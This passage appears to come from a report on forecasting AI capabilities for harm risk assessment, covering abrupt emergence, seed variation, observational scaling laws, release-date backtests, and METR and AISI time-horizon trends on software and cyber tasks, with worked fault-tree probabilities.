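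Some jumps in ability remain when researchers use smooth measures. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and others on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test stayed near chance until training loss fell below a certain level and then improved abruptly, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Gu and others mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The change at that share was also abrupt when the researchers measured loss.

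Some tasks are also impossible for a small model, no matter how testers score it. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that needs a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty.

Researchers call such an abrupt change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. It can happen as models get larger or during the training of a single model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In one set of models, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models became much better at using earlier text, but the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. One explanation is that a model learns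 many separate skills at different times, so their combined effect on the loss looks smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several measures that can vary smoothly, including word length and vocabulary.

An abrupt change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. In an effect called grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, starts to solve new ones. Measurements inside the network show the general solution forming throughout the time in between. Such measurements could provide a warning, but Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence is retrospective, because researchers already knew which mechanism to look for. No one has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large language models, either.

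In Berti and colleagues' survey, the strongest evidence against sharp jumps comes from Sun and Wang, who analysed thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But those models came from many developers with different training recipes. If each recipe produced a jump at a different model size, pooling the results would give a smooth curve that hid the jumps. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, which fits the evidence on both sides.

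If a step depends on an ability that appears suddenly, its curve is close to the switch described earlier, and forecasters mainly need to know whether the planned training run will pass the threshold. A test partway through the run gives limited assurance, since the ability may appear near the end.

### One recipe, two outcomes

Models of the same size can gain or miss an ability depending on their random starting values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

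As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of successful models and their average accuracy rose more gradually, apart from an abrupt change between two and three layers. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore have seen either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its final layers 80 times and retrained each copy on a mix of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies scored near zero on MMLU and another scored 25% or more. The low scorers had failed to learn the answer format, so the split was partly due to format rather than knowledge. However, the split remained when the researchers measured loss on the exam questions. The ordinary training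 loss showed no split, so it couldn't be used to predict which group a copy would fall into.

In such a case, the forecast should be a mixture of two outcomes:

average p(θ) = q(θ) × p₁(θ) + (1 − q(θ)) × p₀(θ)

Here q is the chance that the training run produces the ability, p₁ is the probability of the step if it does, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. Suppose q is 30%, p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 1%. The average is 18.7%, which is far from both p₁ and p₀. If a harm needs three such steps that all depend on the same ability, its probability is 21.6% with the ability and one in a million without it, or 6.5% on average. Multiplying the 18.7% average across the three steps, the error described earlier, would give only 0.65%.

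Two models with the same θ can differ in whether they have the ability, so running the tree separately at each θ does not correct this error. The simulation must also draw whether the model has the ability, once per run, and apply the result to every step that depends on it. The developer should report results for the two outcomes separately. It can prepare safeguards for the worse outcome and find out soon after training which one occurred.

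Seed variation also weakens the evidence from a training ladder. If the chances of gaining an ability at four successive sizes are 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, a ladder with one model at each size has a 41% chance of producing no model with the ability. Training ten models at the third size would give an 89% chance that at least one gains it, and small models are cheap enough to make this practical.

It is unclear how often this happens in full-scale training, which costs too much to repeat hundreds of times. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of repeated training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages whatever the seed, although some runs differed substantially. For most skills, q is therefore probably close to 0 or 1 except near the threshold, where a harm forecast is also most sensitive.

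### A new training method between generations

A new training method can produce a jump that no trend from earlier models would predict. Sinha and colleagues compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, a version that reasons at length before it answers. Without writing out its reasoning, V3 failed at even four additions in a single turn, while R1 managed over 100. Part of the difference comes from the extra computation R1 uses for each answer, but an attacker would benefit from the added ability whatever its source.

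When ability jumps from one generation to the next, as it did for exploit writing in April 2026, outsiders may be unable to tell how much of the jump came from a new method and how much from greater scale. The developer can investigate by training small models with the new method and comparing them with old ones of the same size. If the new models are no better, the developer can check whether success on sub-steps had been rising smoothly, which would suggest that the jump came from how the task was scored. If the jump also appears in smooth measures and the method hasn't changed, that would suggest it came from how the model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump remains when the prompt is changed and when the questions are split into groups, and looking for a mechanism that could explain it.

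Tests on small models can give false negatives because some methods work only at scale. Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA models to write out their reasoning improved their answers to mathematics problems only at around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but helped at around 100 billion.

A forecast can include a new training method as a separate case. In the earlier three-step example, a forecast of θ = 1 gave the harm a probability of 1.6%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new method adds a full unit to θ, which would raise the probability to 32%. The overall probability is then nearly 5%, and about 70% of it comes from the new method. The 10% would have to be estimated from the record of past advances, or by people who know what the developer is working on, because models trained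 by the old method provide no information about it.

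## Observational scaling laws fitted to many existing models

An observational scaling law is a relation between general capability and performance on a particular task, fitted to models that already exist. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the approach. Developers have published hundreds of models, trained in many different ways, and anyone can look up or measure their scores. A training ladder, by contrast, follows one recipe, and few people outside a leading company can afford to build a large one.

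### From a table of scores to a forecast

The simplest way to use public models would be to plot their scores against their training computation. This works poorly because some recipes are far more efficient than others. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, a model called BLOOM used 17 times as much computation as one called Phi-2, yet it scored 31% on MMLU and Phi-2 scored 58%. (Phi-2 trained partly on text written by other models, and its figure leaves out the computation for writing that text.)

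The method therefore measures capability from test scores and uses computation only to compare models within a family (models of different sizes built with the same recipe). It starts from a table of 77 pretrained models in 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and language skills. A smaller table covers models tuned to follow instructions, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

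Principal component analysis then compresses the eight scores into a few numbers. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%.

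Within a family f, each component S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation C:

S = u_f + v_f × log C

The constants u_f and v_f describe how efficiently the family turns computation into capability. The last step is a sigmoid that relates the three components to accuracy on the target task:

accuracy = (1 − h) + h / (1 + e^(−X))

X = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Here 1 − h is a floor of at most 20%. All families share the weights β and the constant α, so dozens of models help to fit one curve, while a typical public family has only three to five models. For a single family, the formula reduces to an ordinary sigmoid in log C. The curve always approaches 100%, so a step that levels off lower needs the ceiling described earlier.

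The forecaster needs to run the target test on only some of the models, so the test can be expensive. Ruan and colleagues predicted how different prompting methods affect performance on school mathematics problems. Twelve models chosen to cover the range of capabilities gave nearly the same curves as 47, but models picked at random gave much worse predictions.

### Tests on stronger and later models

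Ruan and colleagues fitted the method to the 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model. They then predicted the scores of the other 30, the largest of which was trained with 75 times as much. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, the forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on computation alone. With so many models close together in ability, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth sigmoid curves.

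So many of the 47 models were near-perfect at arithmetic that Ruan and colleagues cut the computation limit to a quarter for those tasks. On the Persian questions, few of the weaker models did better than guessing, and the forecast had wider error bars. On an additional task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast did not match the actual trend, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks measures a similar skill. A forecaster could easily face the same problem with an unusual skill needed for a biological or chemical weapon.

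Ruan and colleagues also forecast scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. They held out the top tenth of models, which included GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and accurately predicted their scores from those of clearly weaker models. But there were only a few dozen models in total, so this tested the forecasts on only a handful. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low, and underestimates are the more dangerous error when forecasting harm.

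In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to test them on future models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted performance on the emergent tasks well. Their predictions were slightly off for mathematics problems that models answered without reasoning first, but were still more accurate than predictions based on training compute.

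This is good evidence that capability predicts task scores, because the formulas were fixed in advance. It doesn't test whether planned computation predicts capability, because the inputs were the new models' measured scores on the standard benchmarks. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) raises the related objection that the method is less useful in practice because it assumes the target model has already been trained.

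In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) independently tested the method on 19 kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Kearns predicted performance on each kind from performance on the other 18. The average squared error was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. But the error on problems about the order of events was about seven times the average.

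### One scale for all benchmarks, and a forecast to 2028

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores. Ruan and colleagues' table was missing less than 1% of its scores, but public results for recent models are much less complete. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which 77% of the scores are missing. Its method, which uses every score available for each model, filled in missing scores better than an adapted version of the observational scaling law.

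The θ scale of Ho and colleagues also works when only about a fifth of the possible scores are available. They fit every θ, midpoint and steepness together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. They use WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to set the zero point and fix its steepness at 1, so each extra unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by e, or about 2.7. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated index based on this method, and Anthropic has its own version.

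The estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extend this line to about 4.4 units in October 2028, from 2.65 for GPT-5. To make the number easier to interpret, they convert it into a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes at a given success rate:

time horizon = e^(3.69θ − 4.58)

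The capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The forecast time horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The range is wide because the time horizon grows exponentially with the capability score θ, so a small error in θ becomes a large error in the time horizon. After three years, the uncertainty in the growth rate amounts to 0.66 units of θ, which by itself makes the longest plausible time horizon about 11 times the shortest.

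Even this range assumes that growth follows one straight line. When Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit had it rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. The later rate lies outside the 95% interval for the single line's slope. Over three years, it would add about 0.4 units to the forecast and make the time horizon nearly five times as long.

The same weakness appears in a backtest, where a line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimates progress over the following year, when models trained to reason at length became the leading models. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose that date as the worst case. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its updated index has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. It also cautions that progress may not have sped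 up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Many steps in making a biological weapon lack the clear feedback that an attack on a computer network gives, so one growth rate may not suit both fault trees.

The index could also be used to detect a change in the growth rate after it begins. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when the rate hadn't changed, the same procedure gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A developer could treat such an alarm as a reason to run more tests, but not as proof that its forecasts are out of date.

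### The best score for a given amount of computation

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation once they have tuned the model. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 of their own, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores:

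boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining computation. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models exceed it. At 10^24 operations, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark called MATH, and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

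Zhang and colleagues checked whether the boundaries hold over time by splitting the models into four periods from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitting the curve to each period and testing it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

This is less demanding than it sounds, because the share can't exceed 100% and a curve drawn far too high would also be off by only 2 points. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line, which doesn't depend on computation. A separate measure that does penalise curves for being too high was about 20% better for the sigmoid than for the flat line. Computation therefore helps to predict the best scores, but by less than the coverage figures suggest.

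Zhang and colleagues also limited the test to new models whose computation fell within the range of the older ones, to avoid extrapolation. The test therefore shows that a boundary can hold for several months within that range, but not whether it holds at ten times the largest amount of computation so far, which a developer planning a frontier model often needs to know.

In mathematics, the boundary rose even at scales that earlier models had already reached. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard MATH problems between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training has quickly improved reasoning that a computer can check, and exploiting software flaws may be more like this kind of reasoning than like recalling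 facts. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe could be detected when more models than expected score above the old boundary, but those models would already exist by then.

Tuning also makes a large difference on some tests. Models that had only been pretrained were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following.

A high percentile is more useful than an average for worst-case planning, because an attacker will look for the best available model instead of a typical one. Even if the boundary is exactly right, about 20 of every 1,000 models developers release will exceed it. The boundary also describes only models similar to those in the data, so it could be too low for an uncommon recipe that consistently does better.

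Using the 98th percentile for every step of a fault tree can exaggerate the risk. With three steps, only about 8 in a million models would be above the 98th percentile at all of them if models' strengths at each step were unrelated, compared with 2% if the same models were best at everything. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the top event's probability for each model separately and taking the 98th percentile of the results. To estimate expected damage, the analyst needs the average of those results across the models that attackers are likely to use.

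### Skills that a general factor hides

Ranking models by a single measure of general ability can give the wrong order for a specific skill such as programming. In Ruan and colleagues' table, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 70% on MMLU and 30% on HumanEval, the set of programming problems. CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters, a version trained further on code, scored only 31% on MMLU but 34% on HumanEval.

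Estimates of how much the general factor explains depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Ruan and colleagues found that it explained nearly 80% of the variation, while Epoch AI found that it explained half in its own data. One likely reason is that Ruan and colleagues' models range from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and over such a wide range larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. After adding size to the statistical model, Kearns found several abilities that emerge at different sizes. One of them, which matters for multi-step reasoning and keeping track of changes, was mostly present in the largest models. The leading models of different companies are probably much closer in size than the models in these datasets, so the general factor may be less useful for predicting which of them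 has a particular dangerous skill.

Other data also support using more than one number to describe a model's abilities. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, analysed 285 models on 12 benchmarks and found that four skills fitted the scores better than one. Mathematical skill depended more on the amount of training text, and common-sense reasoning more on model size. Two training plans with the same total computation could therefore produce models with different strengths.

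Ruan and colleagues' forecasts were generally best with three components. Using all three before a model is trained is harder, because the developer also has to forecast each component. When Zhang and colleagues extracted components from their own data, only the first clearly rose with computation. Programming scores carried a lot of weight in the forecasts of agent performance, so the abilities that matter most for an attack may not be the ones that computation predicts best.

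Suppose the programming component has a weight of 4 in the log-odds of success at an attack step. If a developer adds more code to the training data and raises that component by half a unit, the odds of success rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, even if the general component stays the same. The analyst can allow for this by drawing all the components jointly in each simulation run, with their correlations, and giving each step its own weights. This method still covers only skills that the benchmarks measure. To forecast any other dangerous skill, the analyst needs to test it directly on enough existing models to fit a curve.

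### Families with no members yet

Forecasters can't fit a line from computation to capability for a new training recipe until someone has trained at least one model with it. Maia Polo and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that increases in size and training text improve all model families at the same rate, and that families differ only in their starting level. One small model is then enough to estimate a new family's starting level. Cai and colleagues use a similar assumption to give 95% prediction intervals for the scores of larger models when smaller models from the same families were in the data. Nearly all the intervals contained the true scores.

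The assumption of equal rates is only approximate. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying computation by e raises θ by 0.18 units for the first LLaMA family, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. If a developer trains one small model and extrapolates to a thousand times as much computation, the predicted gain is 1.38 units at the LLaMA 2 rate and 0.83 at the LLaMA 3.1 rate. That difference equals about a year of progress at the frontier and, for a step with a steepness of 5, changes the odds of success by a factor of 16. The developer could measure the new family's rate by training a few models at different scales.

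Recipes also improve each year. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from better recipes by subtracting the effect of computation from the overall trend, so a lower estimate for computation means a higher one for recipes. The table shows the predicted gain in θ for a model trained a year from now, calculated from their estimates for each family.

| Rate taken from | Gain from better recipes | Total with 10 times the computation | Total with 100 times the computation |
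|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The three totals nearly agree if computation grows tenfold, because that is close to the past pace of growth, but they differ by 0.23 units if it grows a hundredfold. A developer that plans to keep to the usual pace therefore loses little accuracy by extending the trend over time. A developer that plans an unusually large run needs a good estimate of how much its own recipe gains from computation. These figures don't account for a recipe that improves much faster than past ones.

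People outside the companies also can't download and test the strongest models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models, meaning those with published parameters, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. At 0.55 units a year, that is a gap of about 0.18 units, which would multiply the odds of success by 1.4 for a step with a steepness of 2 and by 2.5 for one with a steepness of 5. Outsiders can place closed models on the capability scale from their benchmark scores, but they often don't know how much computation went into training them. They therefore fit the line from computation to capability mostly to open models, whose training recipes may be less efficient than those of the companies whose next model they want to forecast.

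## Forecasts by release date, checked against what happened

Outsiders can fit a trend to past models' scores by release date and extend it to the next model's release date, even without knowing how much computation went into a leading model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training computation for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026.

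A time trend combines everything that makes models better, such as more computation, better recipes, longer reasoning before each answer and better tools. It stays accurate only while these factors together improve models at the same rate. At the rates Ho and colleagues found for the first LLaMA family, the yearly gain in θ would fall by more than half if computation stopped growing, but the time trend would still give the same forecast.

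AI may also be speeding up AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration.

A company also has a model for some time before releasing it. For harms that can happen before release, such as theft, the forecaster has to move the trend earlier by that delay. If companies start holding models back for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with Astra, a trend in release dates will make progress look slower than it is.

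### Six methods and a backtest

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six ways to forecast the scores of the best models. Each starts from either training computation or release date. Two use a sigmoid curve to predict a test score directly from that input. The other four first predict general capability with a straight line, then convert it to a test score with a sigmoid.

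They tried two measures of capability: the first principal component of scores on several benchmarks, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. As in chess, a model's Elo rating depends on which opponents it beats, so it is meaningful only relative to the other models on the site.

The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks covering reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. The table gives the root-mean-square error, on a scale where 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

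| Capability measure used | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best methods start from the release date, even though release date was the worst predictor of scores in a separate test on all models, not just frontier ones. Its error in that test was 0.146, compared with 0.102 for computation. Release date probably did badly there because companies release small, weak models at the same time as large, strong ones. Among frontier models, release date reflects both growing computation and better recipes, while computation alone doesn't reflect better recipes.

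The backtest is weaker evidence than its small errors suggest. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and each contained few frontier models. None of the six benchmarks required a model to act over many steps, but Pimpale and colleagues went on to forecast performance on tests that do.

### The forecasts for January 2026

The main forecasts used release date and Elo because Elo ratings, unlike benchmark scores, were available for nearly all frontier models. They covered three tests: SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding; Cybench, a set of computer security exercises; and RE-Bench, which measures AI research engineering. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is set at the level of human experts.

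Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on the first two tests with a simple program that let each model use a command line, run Python and edit files. They capped each attempt at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The forecasts from these results assume low capability elicitation, meaning little effort to get the best performance out of a model. For high elicitation, they added the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple program and 62% with the best public program.

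| Test | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Scores of models released around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.8% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | Claude Opus 4.5: 89%; Claude Opus 4.6: 100% (both on 35 tasks) |

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, before the forecast date, and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after it. The high-elicitation forecast was about 6 percentage points too high on SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary error compared with those in the backtest. On Cybench it was at least 23 points too low. Under the forecast, Cybench scores would reach 90% in December 2026, about a year after Opus 4.5 came within a point of that.

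The Cybench scores aren't fully comparable, because they cover only 35 of the test's 40 tasks. If both models had failed all five missing tasks, Opus 4.5 would have scored 78% and Opus 4.6 87.5%, still well above 66%. The missing tasks matter more for the forecast of when models would reach 90%, which had a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Opus 4.6 came out two months before that interval began, but it would have reached 90% on the full test only by solving at least one of the five missing tasks.

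The tools and computing budgets also differed. These scores are more comparable to the high-elicitation forecasts, since a developer has an incentive to show its model at its best. Testing the low-elicitation forecasts would require running the newer models with the same simple program and the same caps.

Both forecasts used the same predicted Elo rating, so an error in the rating would have made both too high or both too low. The odds of success on Cybench were about four times the forecast for Opus 4.5, while the odds of success on SWE-bench Verified were about 0.6 times the forecast for Opus 4.6. At least one of the curves from Elo to test score must therefore have been wrong, or the amount of elicitation changed differently on the two tests. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that low and high elicitation gave similar results on Cybench, and thought this was probably because few people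 had yet tried hard to improve scores on it. A trend fitted to poorly elicited scores will give forecasts that are too low once people try harder to improve them.

They had also warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because almost all their data came from models built before reasoning at length became common. The Cybench result fits that warning, but the SWE-bench result does not.

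An error of this size can greatly change the result of a fault tree. If a harm required three independent steps, each as likely to succeed as an average Cybench task, its probability would be 29% (0.66³) using the forecast and 70% using Opus 4.5's score.

The uncertainty about when a model would reach a given score was also lopsided. For RE-Bench, the forecast put the score at 0.73 in January 2026 and at the expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval extends so far on the late side partly because the time to reach a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress. A speed close to zero delays the date by many years, while a high speed brings it forward only a little. On Cybench, models reached the forecast score earlier than predicted.

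### How time horizons work

Scores on a fixed test stop being useful once models solve nearly all of it. A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task, which has no upper limit in principle. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results last updated in 2026, explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

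ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t. The model's general strength is α, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half gives the 50% time horizon:

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80% success the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so

t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β)

Suppose β is 0.7 and the 50% horizon is 4 hours. The 80% horizon is then about 1 hour, and the chance of completing a 16-hour task is about 20%. (The horizon measures how hard a task is for people. The AI usually finishes much sooner.)

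This is the same sigmoid as before, with log₂ t as the task's midpoint b and β as the steepness a. The capability level θ is now log₂ t₅₀, so θ rises by one each time the horizon doubles. A forecaster who can estimate how long a step toward harm would take a human expert can put that time into the formula to get a rough p(θ).

The result averages over tasks of the same length, which can hide big differences between them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would add little here, as with the clustered errors described earlier, so an attacker with many attempts might complete about two thirds of such tasks instead of nearly all.

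The relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI may not be a straight line either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated the shape of that relation from the data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line. A forecaster who measures horizon growth while models are crossing the 2-to-30-minute range could mistake a small gain in ability for a fast trend.

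### The revised doubling time for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to computer security, with tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a small target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

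If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows over m months by a factor of

2^(m/d)

With a doubling time of 8 months, growth is 2.8-fold over 12 months and 8-fold over 24 months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it is 5.9-fold over 12 months and 34-fold over 24 months.

Suppose an attack needs three consecutive steps that would each take an expert 40 hours. The current model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, β is 0.7, and the steps are independent once the model's ability is fixed. The model now has a 9% chance of completing each step and a 0.07% chance of completing all three. A year later, the chance of completing all three would be 1.0% at the slower rate and 5.0% at the faster one. AISI's revision from the slower rate to the faster one, made within three months, would have raised the estimate almost fivefold.

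The revision also makes the forecast date earlier. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching 8 hours would take a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings. A rough extrapolation from this one model gives a date of late 2028 with the older doubling time and August 2027 with the newer one. In 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of more than 8 hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

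Six tasks are too few to determine the horizon at that length. AISI notes that other long tasks might be harder or easier for AI, and that it has few human completion times for these six. Across the whole set, it timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tests can't measure how quickly the strongest models' success rate would fall on longer tasks.

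AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do with more tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In its larger simulated attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that recent models gain the most from bigger token budgets. The horizon for an attacker with plenty of money may therefore be growing faster than the published one.

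The trend does not depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time from the data before Mythos Preview gives doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. But this range reflects only the choice among past models, so it did not indicate that the next two would be far above the trend line.

### METR's estimates and the end of its scale

METR's estimates of the doubling time, which are based mostly on software engineering tasks, have also shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the full history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Those rates imply yearly growth by factors of 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5. A forecaster has to choose between a long period, which gives a steadier estimate, and a short one, which reflects a change of pace sooner.

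One forecast was out of date within weeks because it relied on a trend from too long a period. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about 5 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast was much too low. METR had by then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings predicted for the year had already happened.

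That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR locates a model's ability between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks. Cotra's post counts 19 tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the newly expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

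The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the scale. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. Because the error was larger for recent models, it changed the slope of the trend as well as its height.

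An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the human times enter the analysis and found that the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about 6 months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

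METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the results show horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a work week. A work week is roughly the top of the range Cotra gave for the end of the year, although the comparison is inexact because the set of tasks is new. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

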